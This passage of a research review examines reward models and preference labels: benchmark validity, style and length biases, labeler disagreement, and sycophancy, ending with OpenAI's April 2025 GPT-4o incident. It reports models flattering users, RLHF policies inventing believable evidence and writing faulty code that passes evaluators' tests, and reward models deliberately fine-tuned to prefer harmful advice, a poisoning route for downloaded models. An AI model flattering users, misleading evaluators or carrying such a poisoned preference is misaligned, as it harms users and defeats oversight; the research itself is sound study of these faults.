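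| Math | 183 | What kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°? | Reaches the correct result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Give a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun | Declines | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | What were the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945? | Answers this question and not a related one | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Name a color of the rainbow | Gives any valid color | 81.2 |

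Ties items have several right answers. One part of the score measures whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and the other measures whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.8 and "brown" 0, the reward model passes both. If "red" scores 5, "green" 1 and "brown" 0, the order is still correct, but the spread exceeds the gap, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to say "red" every time.

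The labels are more reliable in some domains than in others. A program checks the constraints on instructions, and Malik and colleagues verified the math items by hand. For factuality, GPT-4o sorted the answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked them. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed, but any error that both missed would remain. The safety labels also reflect a judgment about what a model should do. The researchers left out the most disputed categories, but some people would still prefer a careful guide to the tattoo gun over a refusal.

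Leading reward models scored 20 points or more lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The best average in 2025 was 84.1, and a year later it had barely changed. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* reported 85.0 for a system in which the language model Qwen3.5-27B looks up suitable criteria, runs checks and records its evidence on each criterion before deciding. With extra material for individual items, such as reference answers, the system reached 86.0. The same language model scored 81.1 as an ordinary judge and 77.7 when the researchers simply pasted the general resources into its prompt.

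Precise instruction following is still the weakest area for reward models. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a judge that writes a rubric for each task and uses tools to check the answer. The judge scored 55.0 in this area, and the next best model in the comparison scored 41.9. Skywork's reward model had scored 66.3 the year before.

### What a benchmark score predicts

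To test whether RewardBench 2 predicts results in use, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's average score on the benchmark and the quality of its picks was 0.87. This is strong, but a high correlation is easier to get when the reward models range from very poor to very good, as these did. The answers also came from a fairly weak policy, Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning. Stronger policies gave mostly correct answers, so the answers differed little in quality.

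The researchers then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Before PPO, it averaged 54.1 on nine automatic tests. A version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The table shows the range of results in each group:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tülu models, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
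| Three poor ones, also built from Tülu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Five built from another model or trained on other prompts | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The benchmark identified the reward models that were bad enough to do harm, but scores above about 50 barely predicted the outcome of PPO. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet PPO against it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. That reward model was built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tülu model. The other benchmarks tested, including the first RewardBench, showed the same pattern.

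Best-of-n uses a reward model in nearly the same way as the benchmark does, to rank a handful of answers from a fixed model. PPO also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. Razin and colleagues proved that a policy learns slowly from even an accurate reward model if its likely answers get similar scores. The policy also changes during PPO and begins to produce answers unlike those in the test. Malik and colleagues established that a mismatch between reward model and policy lowers the result, but did not establish why. They reported the best checkpoint of each run, so their figures also leave out any decline from overoptimization. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

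Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models by having people judge policies trained with them. They took nine reward models that did well on the first RewardBench and had each one score 16 Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a random place in the ranking. They then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes.

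The best policy scored 38 points higher than the untrained model on the Arena's scale, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against it. Four of the nine policies were no better than the untrained model. One of these was trained with a reward model of 340 billion parameters, by far the largest in the trial. Among these strong reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

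Frick and colleagues looked for measures that would have done better. The best was plain accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena, ahead of accuracy on questions with a checkable answer. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted outcomes better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. The headline correlation was 0.77, but with nine policies that is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also picked the measure after comparing many, and it suits the target because both the test and the outcome consist of votes on the same website.

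*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a smaller trial, training one policy by RLHF against each of three reward models. ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score, 66.5, but produced the weakest policy, which scored 71.5 on MT-Bench, a conversation test. FsfairX scored 62.9 on RewardBench 2, and its policy scored 73.6 on MT-Bench. The average over five benchmarks ranked the three in the right order, but three policies are too few to show that averaging is the solution.

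Reward models for images and text have the same problem. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares two small reward models trained on different parts of one dataset. They scored almost the same on a general benchmark, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On another benchmark, one scored 72.0 for detecting hallucinations and 63.4 for reasoning, while the other scored 78.4 and 56.8. Across eight sets of captioning and question-answering tasks, benchmark accuracy did not predict how much a reward model improved best-of-n. The gain depended on the available answers, particularly on whether the most common answer was already reliable. This result conflicts with the correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found for text, which may therefore not carry over to other answer pools.

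### What raises a score apart from quality

An average can also hide why a reward model scores one answer higher than another. To find out, researchers change one property of an answer and measure how the score changes.

RM-Bench does this for style. It presents correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate versions, which differ in length and formatting. At the easy level, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. At the normal level, the styles match, and at the hard level, the incorrect answer is the more elaborate one. A reward model that judged only content would score the same at all three. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects results for many models, four of which appear here beside their RewardBench 2 scores:

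| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 75.3 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 | 72.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 84.1 |

When style and correctness conflict, the two Gemma models score below the 50% expected from guessing, although both beat ArmoRM on RewardBench 2. Some reward models are less biased toward style. Skywork's newer model loses only about 10 points between the easy and hard levels, and an experimental version trained on more data loses 4.

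Length alone is a poor guide to correctness. Given one right and one wrong answer, a baseline that Frick and colleagues built to judge answers by length picked the right one 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time in programming. Two trained reward models also did worse than chance in programming, at 44% and 49%. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 between answer length and score in a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user needs. RM-Bench is better evidence of bias because it controls for content.

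Reward models also tend to favor answers from their own model family. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and used reward models built from Tülu, Llama and Qwen to rank them. Each family of reward models ranked its own family's answers somewhat higher than the other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. A developer who compares several policies with one reward model may therefore favor the policy from that reward model's family.

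Rewording an answer without changing its meaning should leave its score about the same. ReWordBench tests this by paraphrasing items from the first RewardBench and adding typos to them. Malik and colleagues cite its results as a sign that reward models are surprisingly brittle. Generative judges can be unstable even without rewording. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a generative judge reversed its verdict on 22% of items, compared with 0.2% for a reward model that scores answers one at a time. Scoring answers separately prevents their order from affecting the scores.

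Agreement with the user is harder to test, because the user may be right. The rubric of Gaebler and colleagues handles this by removing the user's opinion from the prompt. Their fitted reward favored sycophancy even though a language model had supplied the rankings, so the bias can enter a reward without human labelers. Human labelers can also introduce it through their own preference for agreement.

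### A thousand pairs of bad advice

These biases all arose by accident, but Puri and Prakash deliberately trained one in to see how far it would spread and whether a benchmark would reveal it. Betley and colleagues had shown in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on insecure code can become harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash looked for this effect in two leading reward models, the Skywork-Reward-V2 versions based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

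In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote questions from people seeking advice, each with one sound answer and one harmful answer. In one example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure during a fever. Both answers identify the likely cause, but the sound one tells the parent to have the child seen that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to hurry to the emergency department. The harmful answers seem calm and competent, and they are similar to the sound ones in length and hedging. The questions state no belief or plan, so a reward model cannot simply be learning to favor answers that agree with the user.

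The researchers labeled the harmful answers as chosen and fine-tuned each reward model for one pass over 1,000 such pairs, all medical or all financial. The test pairs covered these two domains and six others: careers, law, home safety, relationships, sports and computer security. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them, so the reward models could not succeed by recognizing DeepSeek's style. The table also includes a control, described below:

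| Test | Original | Politeness control | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based: harmful advice scored higher (799 pairs) | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Llama-based: harmful answer to a broad question scored higher (800 pairs) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Llama-based: RewardBench 2 | 83.8 | – | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen-based: harmful advice scored higher | 0% | 7.3% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
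| Qwen-based: harmful answer to a broad question scored higher | 1.1% | 0.6% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen-based: RewardBench 2 | 77.9 | – | 74.4 | 74.8 |

In the seven domains it had not been trained on, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful advice in 86% of pairs after medical training and 97% after financial training. The rates were lowest for relationship advice, at 55% and 90%. The effect was much weaker on the broad questions, which Betley and colleagues had written for language models. Among these questions, the effect was strong for one about a husband and almost absent for one about historical figures.

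RewardBench 2 detected little of the damage. The Llama-based model lost 5.3 points after medical training and 4.8 after financial training, and both damaged versions still outscored the untouched Qwen-based model. In the safety domain, they lost only 11.0 and 6.6 points. Items in that domain mostly test whether a reward model scores a refusal higher when the request is harmful. In the training pairs, the requests were harmless and the advice was bad, so the damaged models could still favor refusals of harmful requests while also favoring dangerous advice in response to harmless ones.

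For the control, the researchers used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and labeled the more polite one as chosen. The resulting 9.5% shows that most of the reversal came from the harmful content and not from fine-tuning itself. But the control is imperfect because its polite answers were also 29% longer, hedged more, and tended to be less specific. The harmful answers in the test also hedged more and were more reassuring, which may account for the 9.5%. The control's figure rose to 19.4% when the researchers trained all the parameters instead of the small set of added ones used in the main runs.

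Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs. Language models don't produce scores, so they compared the probability per token that each model assigned to the two answers. For Llama, the share of pairs in which the harmful answer was more probable rose from 24.8% to between 54% and 56% with supervised fine-tuning, and to between 67% and 71% with DPO. For Qwen, it rose from 22.5% to about 47% and 30%, respectively. They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. This is plausible, but probability per token also depends on how ordinary the wording is, and the language models started from a different baseline than the reward models. In conversation, the language models trained with supervised fine-tuning gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time, and those trained with DPO gave none in 800 attempts.

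The proposed mechanism concerns the hidden state at the last token, φ, which the scalar head multiplies by its weights η. That product can also be written as

r = |φ| × |η| × cos α

where α is the angle between the two lists of numbers, seen as directions in space. In the Llama-based model, |φ| is about 145 and |η| about 1, and fine-tuning barely changed either, so the score depends almost entirely on the angle. Originally the cosine averaged 0.209 for sound advice and −0.049 for harmful advice. This gives scores of about 30 and −7, a gap of 37.

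Fine-tuning brought the hidden states for sound and harmful answers closer together, from 27.6° apart to about 4°. The politeness control did this just as much, and it shrank the gap in scores to about 3, with sound advice still scoring higher. Only training on harmful advice also turned the hidden states for harmful answers slightly closer to the head's direction than those for sound ones. After medical training, a difference of little more than one degree was enough to reverse the preference, with cosines of about 0 for sound answers and 0.018 for harmful ones, and scores of 0 and 2.6.

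The order of events supports this account. Most of the compression had happened by step 10 of 63, when the Llama-based model still preferred the sound advice in at least 92% of pairs. Whether compression is necessary is unclear, because the language models trained with DPO moved towards the harmful answers while their hidden states for the two kinds of answer moved further apart.

A developer could look for such damage by comparing the spread of scores with that of the original model, since accuracy can stay the same when a gap falls from 37 to 3. But this check is limited, because harmless fine-tuning also narrowed the spread in the control. Direct tests with pairs of good and bad advice would be more informative. Puri and Prakash point out that developers often download open reward models and use them unchanged, which would give an attacker an opportunity. Because they did not train a policy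 against a damaged reward model, the harm to users is an inference. Both reward models also come from one laboratory, and the researchers ran most settings only once.

### Rewards built from named criteria

A developer can see from an angle between hidden states that a preference has changed, but the angle doesn't describe the preference in terms that anyone could edit. The rubric that Gaebler and colleagues derived from Anthropic's constitution has a separate weight for each behavior. They later tested whether changing a weight changes the trained model as expected.

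They wrote 2,000 questions on 25 political topics in the United States. They then raised the weight on conservative argument, lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, and fine-tuned three language models on the answers the new reward ranked first. All three shifted towards conservative positions, including on topics left out of the training. The changes had little effect on how harmful the answers were. Penalizing sycophancy made the trained models substantially less sensitive to users' opinions, also on new topics.

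Named criteria can also limit what a reward model learns from bad labels. Gaebler and colleagues trained ordinary and rubric-based reward models on preference labels with a deliberate gender bias. The ordinary models largely reproduced the bias, while the rubric-based ones reproduced much less of it. A weighted sum of rubric scores can express a bias only through the listed behaviors, whereas a scalar head can use anything in the hidden state. The risk extends beyond artificial labels, since Gaebler and colleagues cite 2025 work by Christian and colleagues on reward models that learn harmful stereotypes.

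The restriction also means that a rubric cannot reward a good quality that nobody listed. Developers can inspect only part of how the reward is computed. They can see the weight on "excessively harsh feedback", but a language model decides how harsh each answer is, and its scores may depend on length, style or familiar wording, as an ordinary reward model's can.

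## Studies of the people who give the labels

Researchers who test reward models mostly take the labels as given and check how well the models' scores match them. Others have studied the labelers to find out what a preference label measures.

### Who the labelers were and how often they agreed

OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labelers partly because their judgments matched those of its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues compared how candidates and researchers flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, looking for about 75% agreement. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they could judge sensitive speech. Three quarters of the 19 labelers who answered a later survey were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

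Pairs of these labelers agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. The second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening is unlikely to explain the consistency. In the summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons doesn't allow the same calculation. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, report that it contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, with one annotator per prompt and no record of who gave which label.

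Agreement limits how well a reward model can predict labels. Suppose a share p of labelers prefers the more popular answer in a pair. Two labelers chosen at random then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A reward model's input doesn't identify who will give the next label, so its most accurate strategy is to predict the popular answer, which is right with probability p. If all pairs were equally divisive, 72.6% agreement would mean that p is 0.84. But labelers would also agree about that often if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the best possible accuracy would then be 0.45 + 0.55/2, or about 73%. Any other mixture with the same agreement rate gives a best possible accuracy between 73% and 84%.

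OpenAI's reward models predicted 72.4% of labels from the people whose labels they were trained on, which may have been close to the highest possible accuracy or 11 points below it. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from four fifths of the labelers and tested them on labels from the rest, accuracy was 69.6%, so the models had mostly learned preferences that this pool of contractors shared. The limit on accuracy applies only to predicting individual labels. A reward model could match the majority's choice on every pair, though the majority could still be wrong.

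Much less is known about the people who label data for current models. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce most of the data for popular models, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Error and taste

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which is disagreement caused by lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which is disagreement caused by labelers' beliefs and experiences. Developers should remove the noise and record the signal. The two can be hard to separate because their causes interact. In an example from *Beyond Consensus* (2026), different groups of people read ambiguous wording in systematically different ways.

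Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to measure the share of each kind. They used two datasets, MultiPref, in which four labelers judged each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five did. They set aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Labelers disagreed about the better answer on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one labeler strongly preferred one answer while another strongly preferred the other.

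The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and assigned causes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Whether pretending to be a database server means describing one or acting as one | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 or 53 words on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
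| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Literary taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | How to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled arithmetic question | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
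| Two ways of refusing | A question with a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A wrong algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Errors played a part in only a minority of disagreements, which is evidence against treating all disagreement as noise. But the researchers inferred the causes from the answers rather than asking the labelers. If a labeler clicked at random and happened to pick the shorter answer, the researchers could mistake that for a preference for brevity. They also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes.

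Reward models' scores barely reflect these differences. On pairs that most labelers called a tie, a leading Skywork reward model gave the answer it scored higher a 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% on pairs where labelers agreed on a winner. Another reward model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined grades, scored answers 1.57 points apart when labelers agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed. A policy trained on such scores gets nearly as much reward for taking one side where labelers disagree as for giving an answer they all prefer.

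### Preferences across groups and countries

To find out who prefers what, researchers have to record who gave each label. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used the crowdwork site Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. They matched the British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller national studies to spread the other participants across world regions. The full sample is still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

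Participants held six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

The ranking of the models depended on the topic and the participants. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversation, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. Some participants asked nearly identical questions. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People in such groups still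 preferred different replies, so the differences don't come only from people asking about different things.

No model suited most participants. In the American sample, the most popular model won 45% of the time when it appeared with three others chosen at random, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

A preference dataset can record only choices among the answers offered. If someone tells a chatbot about a loss and all four replies are secular, no label will show that some people would prefer one that draws on their faith. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how often this happens. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four replies: two that expressed opposite values, one that was balanced, and the default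 reply of Llama 3.3 70B. Most prompts concerned one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus economic and physical security.

People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, but 21 language models answering the same prompts in English almost always favored secular values and self-expression. That position matched 41% of people's preferences. Four ordinary samples from one model included a traditional reply 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

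The researchers used a judge based on GPT-4o to label answers as a person with a given value would. Policies fine-tuned on ordinary samples hardly moved toward that value, even when those samples were PRISM's replies from 21 models. Those trained on the deliberately varied replies won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original model.

The survey probably overstates how far people's settled values differ. Each person's score on a dimension comes from only about seven prompts, so inconsistent choices alone would spread the scores out. The finding about language models doesn't depend on this, because people can't choose an answer they are never shown.

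The team used varied replies to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can measure how much people disagree, which neither PRISM nor Anthropic's dataset allows.

### One reward or many

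A reward model trained on everyone's pooled labels ranks answers by something like the Borda count, and some people lose out. Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate who those people are. They had random groups of participants choose the model they rated highest on average, then measured how well it suited everyone else. Groups of 10 were more likely to make a poor choice than groups of 100. Models chosen by groups of 100 white Americans suited the American sample on average at least as well as models chosen by representative groups, but they suited non-white participants less well.

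Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed keeping labelers' disagreement in the reward. They trained reward models on every label instead of the majority's choice, and had them predict a distribution of scores for each answer. These models were better at telling divisive pairs from pairs that labelers agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could then treat divisive pairs as ties, or apply a fixed policy such as asking the user to clarify. But labelers also disagree when some of them miss an error, and treating such a pair as a tie would reward the wrong answer as much as the right one.

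Personalized rewards would avoid the need for one shared ranking. Community Alignment is better suited to them than PRISM because its median annotator held 26 conversations, while PRISM's held six. Kirk and colleagues object that people may want things that harm them, such as a chatbot that presents itself as human, or things that conflict with other people's interests.

Personalization can also make a model too agreeable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 language models messages from invented users, many of whom made claims that called for correction. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation from a different invented user also raised it, so a match with the user's identity isn't the only cause. The result suggests that personalized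 reward models could have the same problem, but the study didn't test them because it changed the prompt and not the reward.

### How much preference data rewards agreement

Sycophancy could also come from ordinary preference labels. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression fitted to these features predicted the human choice correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

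Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response labelers preferred, though not always the strongest. Labelers also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then tested what happens when agreement and truth conflict. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Three kinds of reply competed:

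- a short correction written by a person
- a correction with an explanation, written by a language model
- a convincing reply that agreed with the user, chosen as the best of 4,096 samples by a preference model

The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure overstates the model's bias toward agreement because it compares a highly optimized reply with a bare correction. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, although only the sycophantic replies had been optimized by selection.

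Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each sycophantic reply with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Their mistakes came from being unable to tell which of two persuasive texts was true. Flattery can't explain these mistakes, because the workers did not hold the false beliefs themselves.

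As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, it gave more biased feedback on users' texts and repeated more of their mistakes. However, selecting answers with the preference model used in that training reduced some forms of sycophancy. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels can't be the only source of sycophancy.

A weakness of this analysis is that agreeing with a user is often the right response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They sampled pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In many pairs, both answers agreed with the user equally. Where they differed, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment.

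The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with correct factual claims. One exception was invalid moral or interpersonal claims made by Chatbot Arena users. For these, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, the difference was −2 points. Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, which may make agreement more attractive, but the datasets also differ in their labelers and answers. Lambert raises the option of having someone other than the prompt's author label the answers, but a live conversation can't easily continue while a second person chooses each reply.

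### Answers that mislead their evaluators

A slight bias in the labels could grow once a policy optimizes against it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people would notice. In the first task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, it wrote a program. Both tasks have a known standard of correctness, which the researchers kept out of the training reward.

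For the questions, they trained Llama 2 7B with PPO against one of two reward models. One was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. For the programs, they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests.

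Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students of computer science or electronics then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments. Correctness barely changed with training, but the evaluators' judgments did:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
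|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than chance. They used all their time on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they had not become careless. The trained policy invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

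Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models were not given the passage at all. A policy trained this way can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. Wen replied that judges in earlier work had also lacked the full text. Those judges, however, had other information to check an argument against.

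Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena setting with the full passages, the newer Llama 3.1 and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had shown no gain. When they left out text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passages.

They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The measurements of the evaluators therefore remain valid, and they show that optimizing for persuasiveness can mislead attentive people. But they are poor evidence that RLHF does this when the reward model has the information to judge correctness. The programming result is less affected, although about a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short.

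### Giving labelers time, tools and expertise

The people in these experiments made their mistakes under conditions a developer could change. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes with a long passage, while groups of three to five people with no time limit had produced the correct answers. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers could not look anything up. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, the policy improved at the task and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. More accurate labels should bring training closer to that result.

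Skywork-Reward-V2 provides the most direct evidence that annotators give better labels with help. Its annotators' labels improved the reward model far more when they could consult search engines and language models. But the study measured average benchmark accuracy, not resistance to persuasive falsehoods.

Other proposals have a model help the labeler by splitting a task into parts, writing test cases, criticizing an answer or debating another model. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of these methods have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. This is a serious gap because the helper may miss the same errors as the policy or argue persuasively for the wrong side.

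Expert labelers are most useful when a question has a factually correct answer. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed about summaries no more often than OpenAI's contractors agreed about answers, and experts can't decide for a user how long an answer should be. Careful labeling is also expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, and says much of the early data is likely to be thrown away.

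### Quick choices and considered wishes

Even better-informed labels would record only what someone chose on one occasion. PRISM lets researchers compare such choices with what people say they want. Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was that a language model be factual, fluent, creative and so on. Afterward, they rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of reply. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the task design may explain this.

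Neither rating is clearly the better guide. A survey answer requires no trade-off and concerns no particular case, while a choice between replies can depend on length or tone. Participants also differed on whether a model should reflect their values. Their ratings for this averaged 54 out of 100, with a wide spread, while factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89.

Large samples can show how a population answers a question, and repeated labels can show how consistently, but neither shows what people would choose after discussing it with others. Kirk and colleagues expect that those choices could differ from judgments collected one person at a time. Many labelers, like OpenAI's contractors, also judge on someone else's behalf. None of these studies asked people to judge an answer again after acting on it, when they would know whether the advice was good.

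## Reports from deployed systems

Once a model is in a product, users judge its answers to their own questions, and the developer can observe how training affected its behavior. Most published evidence on this comes from developers, who choose which faults to describe and which figures to report. The evidence usually has no control group, because a company that finds a fault after release seldom trains a second model that differs only in the suspected reward.

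### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that this behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

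OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes in an update. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

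A made-up example shows how this can happen when training adds up several weighted rewards. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from users' ratings gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the ratings have 10% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, 0.92 to 0.63. If they have half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60, even though the primary reward's scores haven't changed.

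A thumbs-up also differs from a preference pair because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative, and that answer may be about the user's own plans or opinions. OpenAI does not explain how it turned these ratings into a reward, or whether its primary signal came from a reward model trained on human comparisons. The incident is therefore not a direct test of the standard method.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they make a model that has learned to win approval look better. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, though several were more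 concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when A/B results are good.

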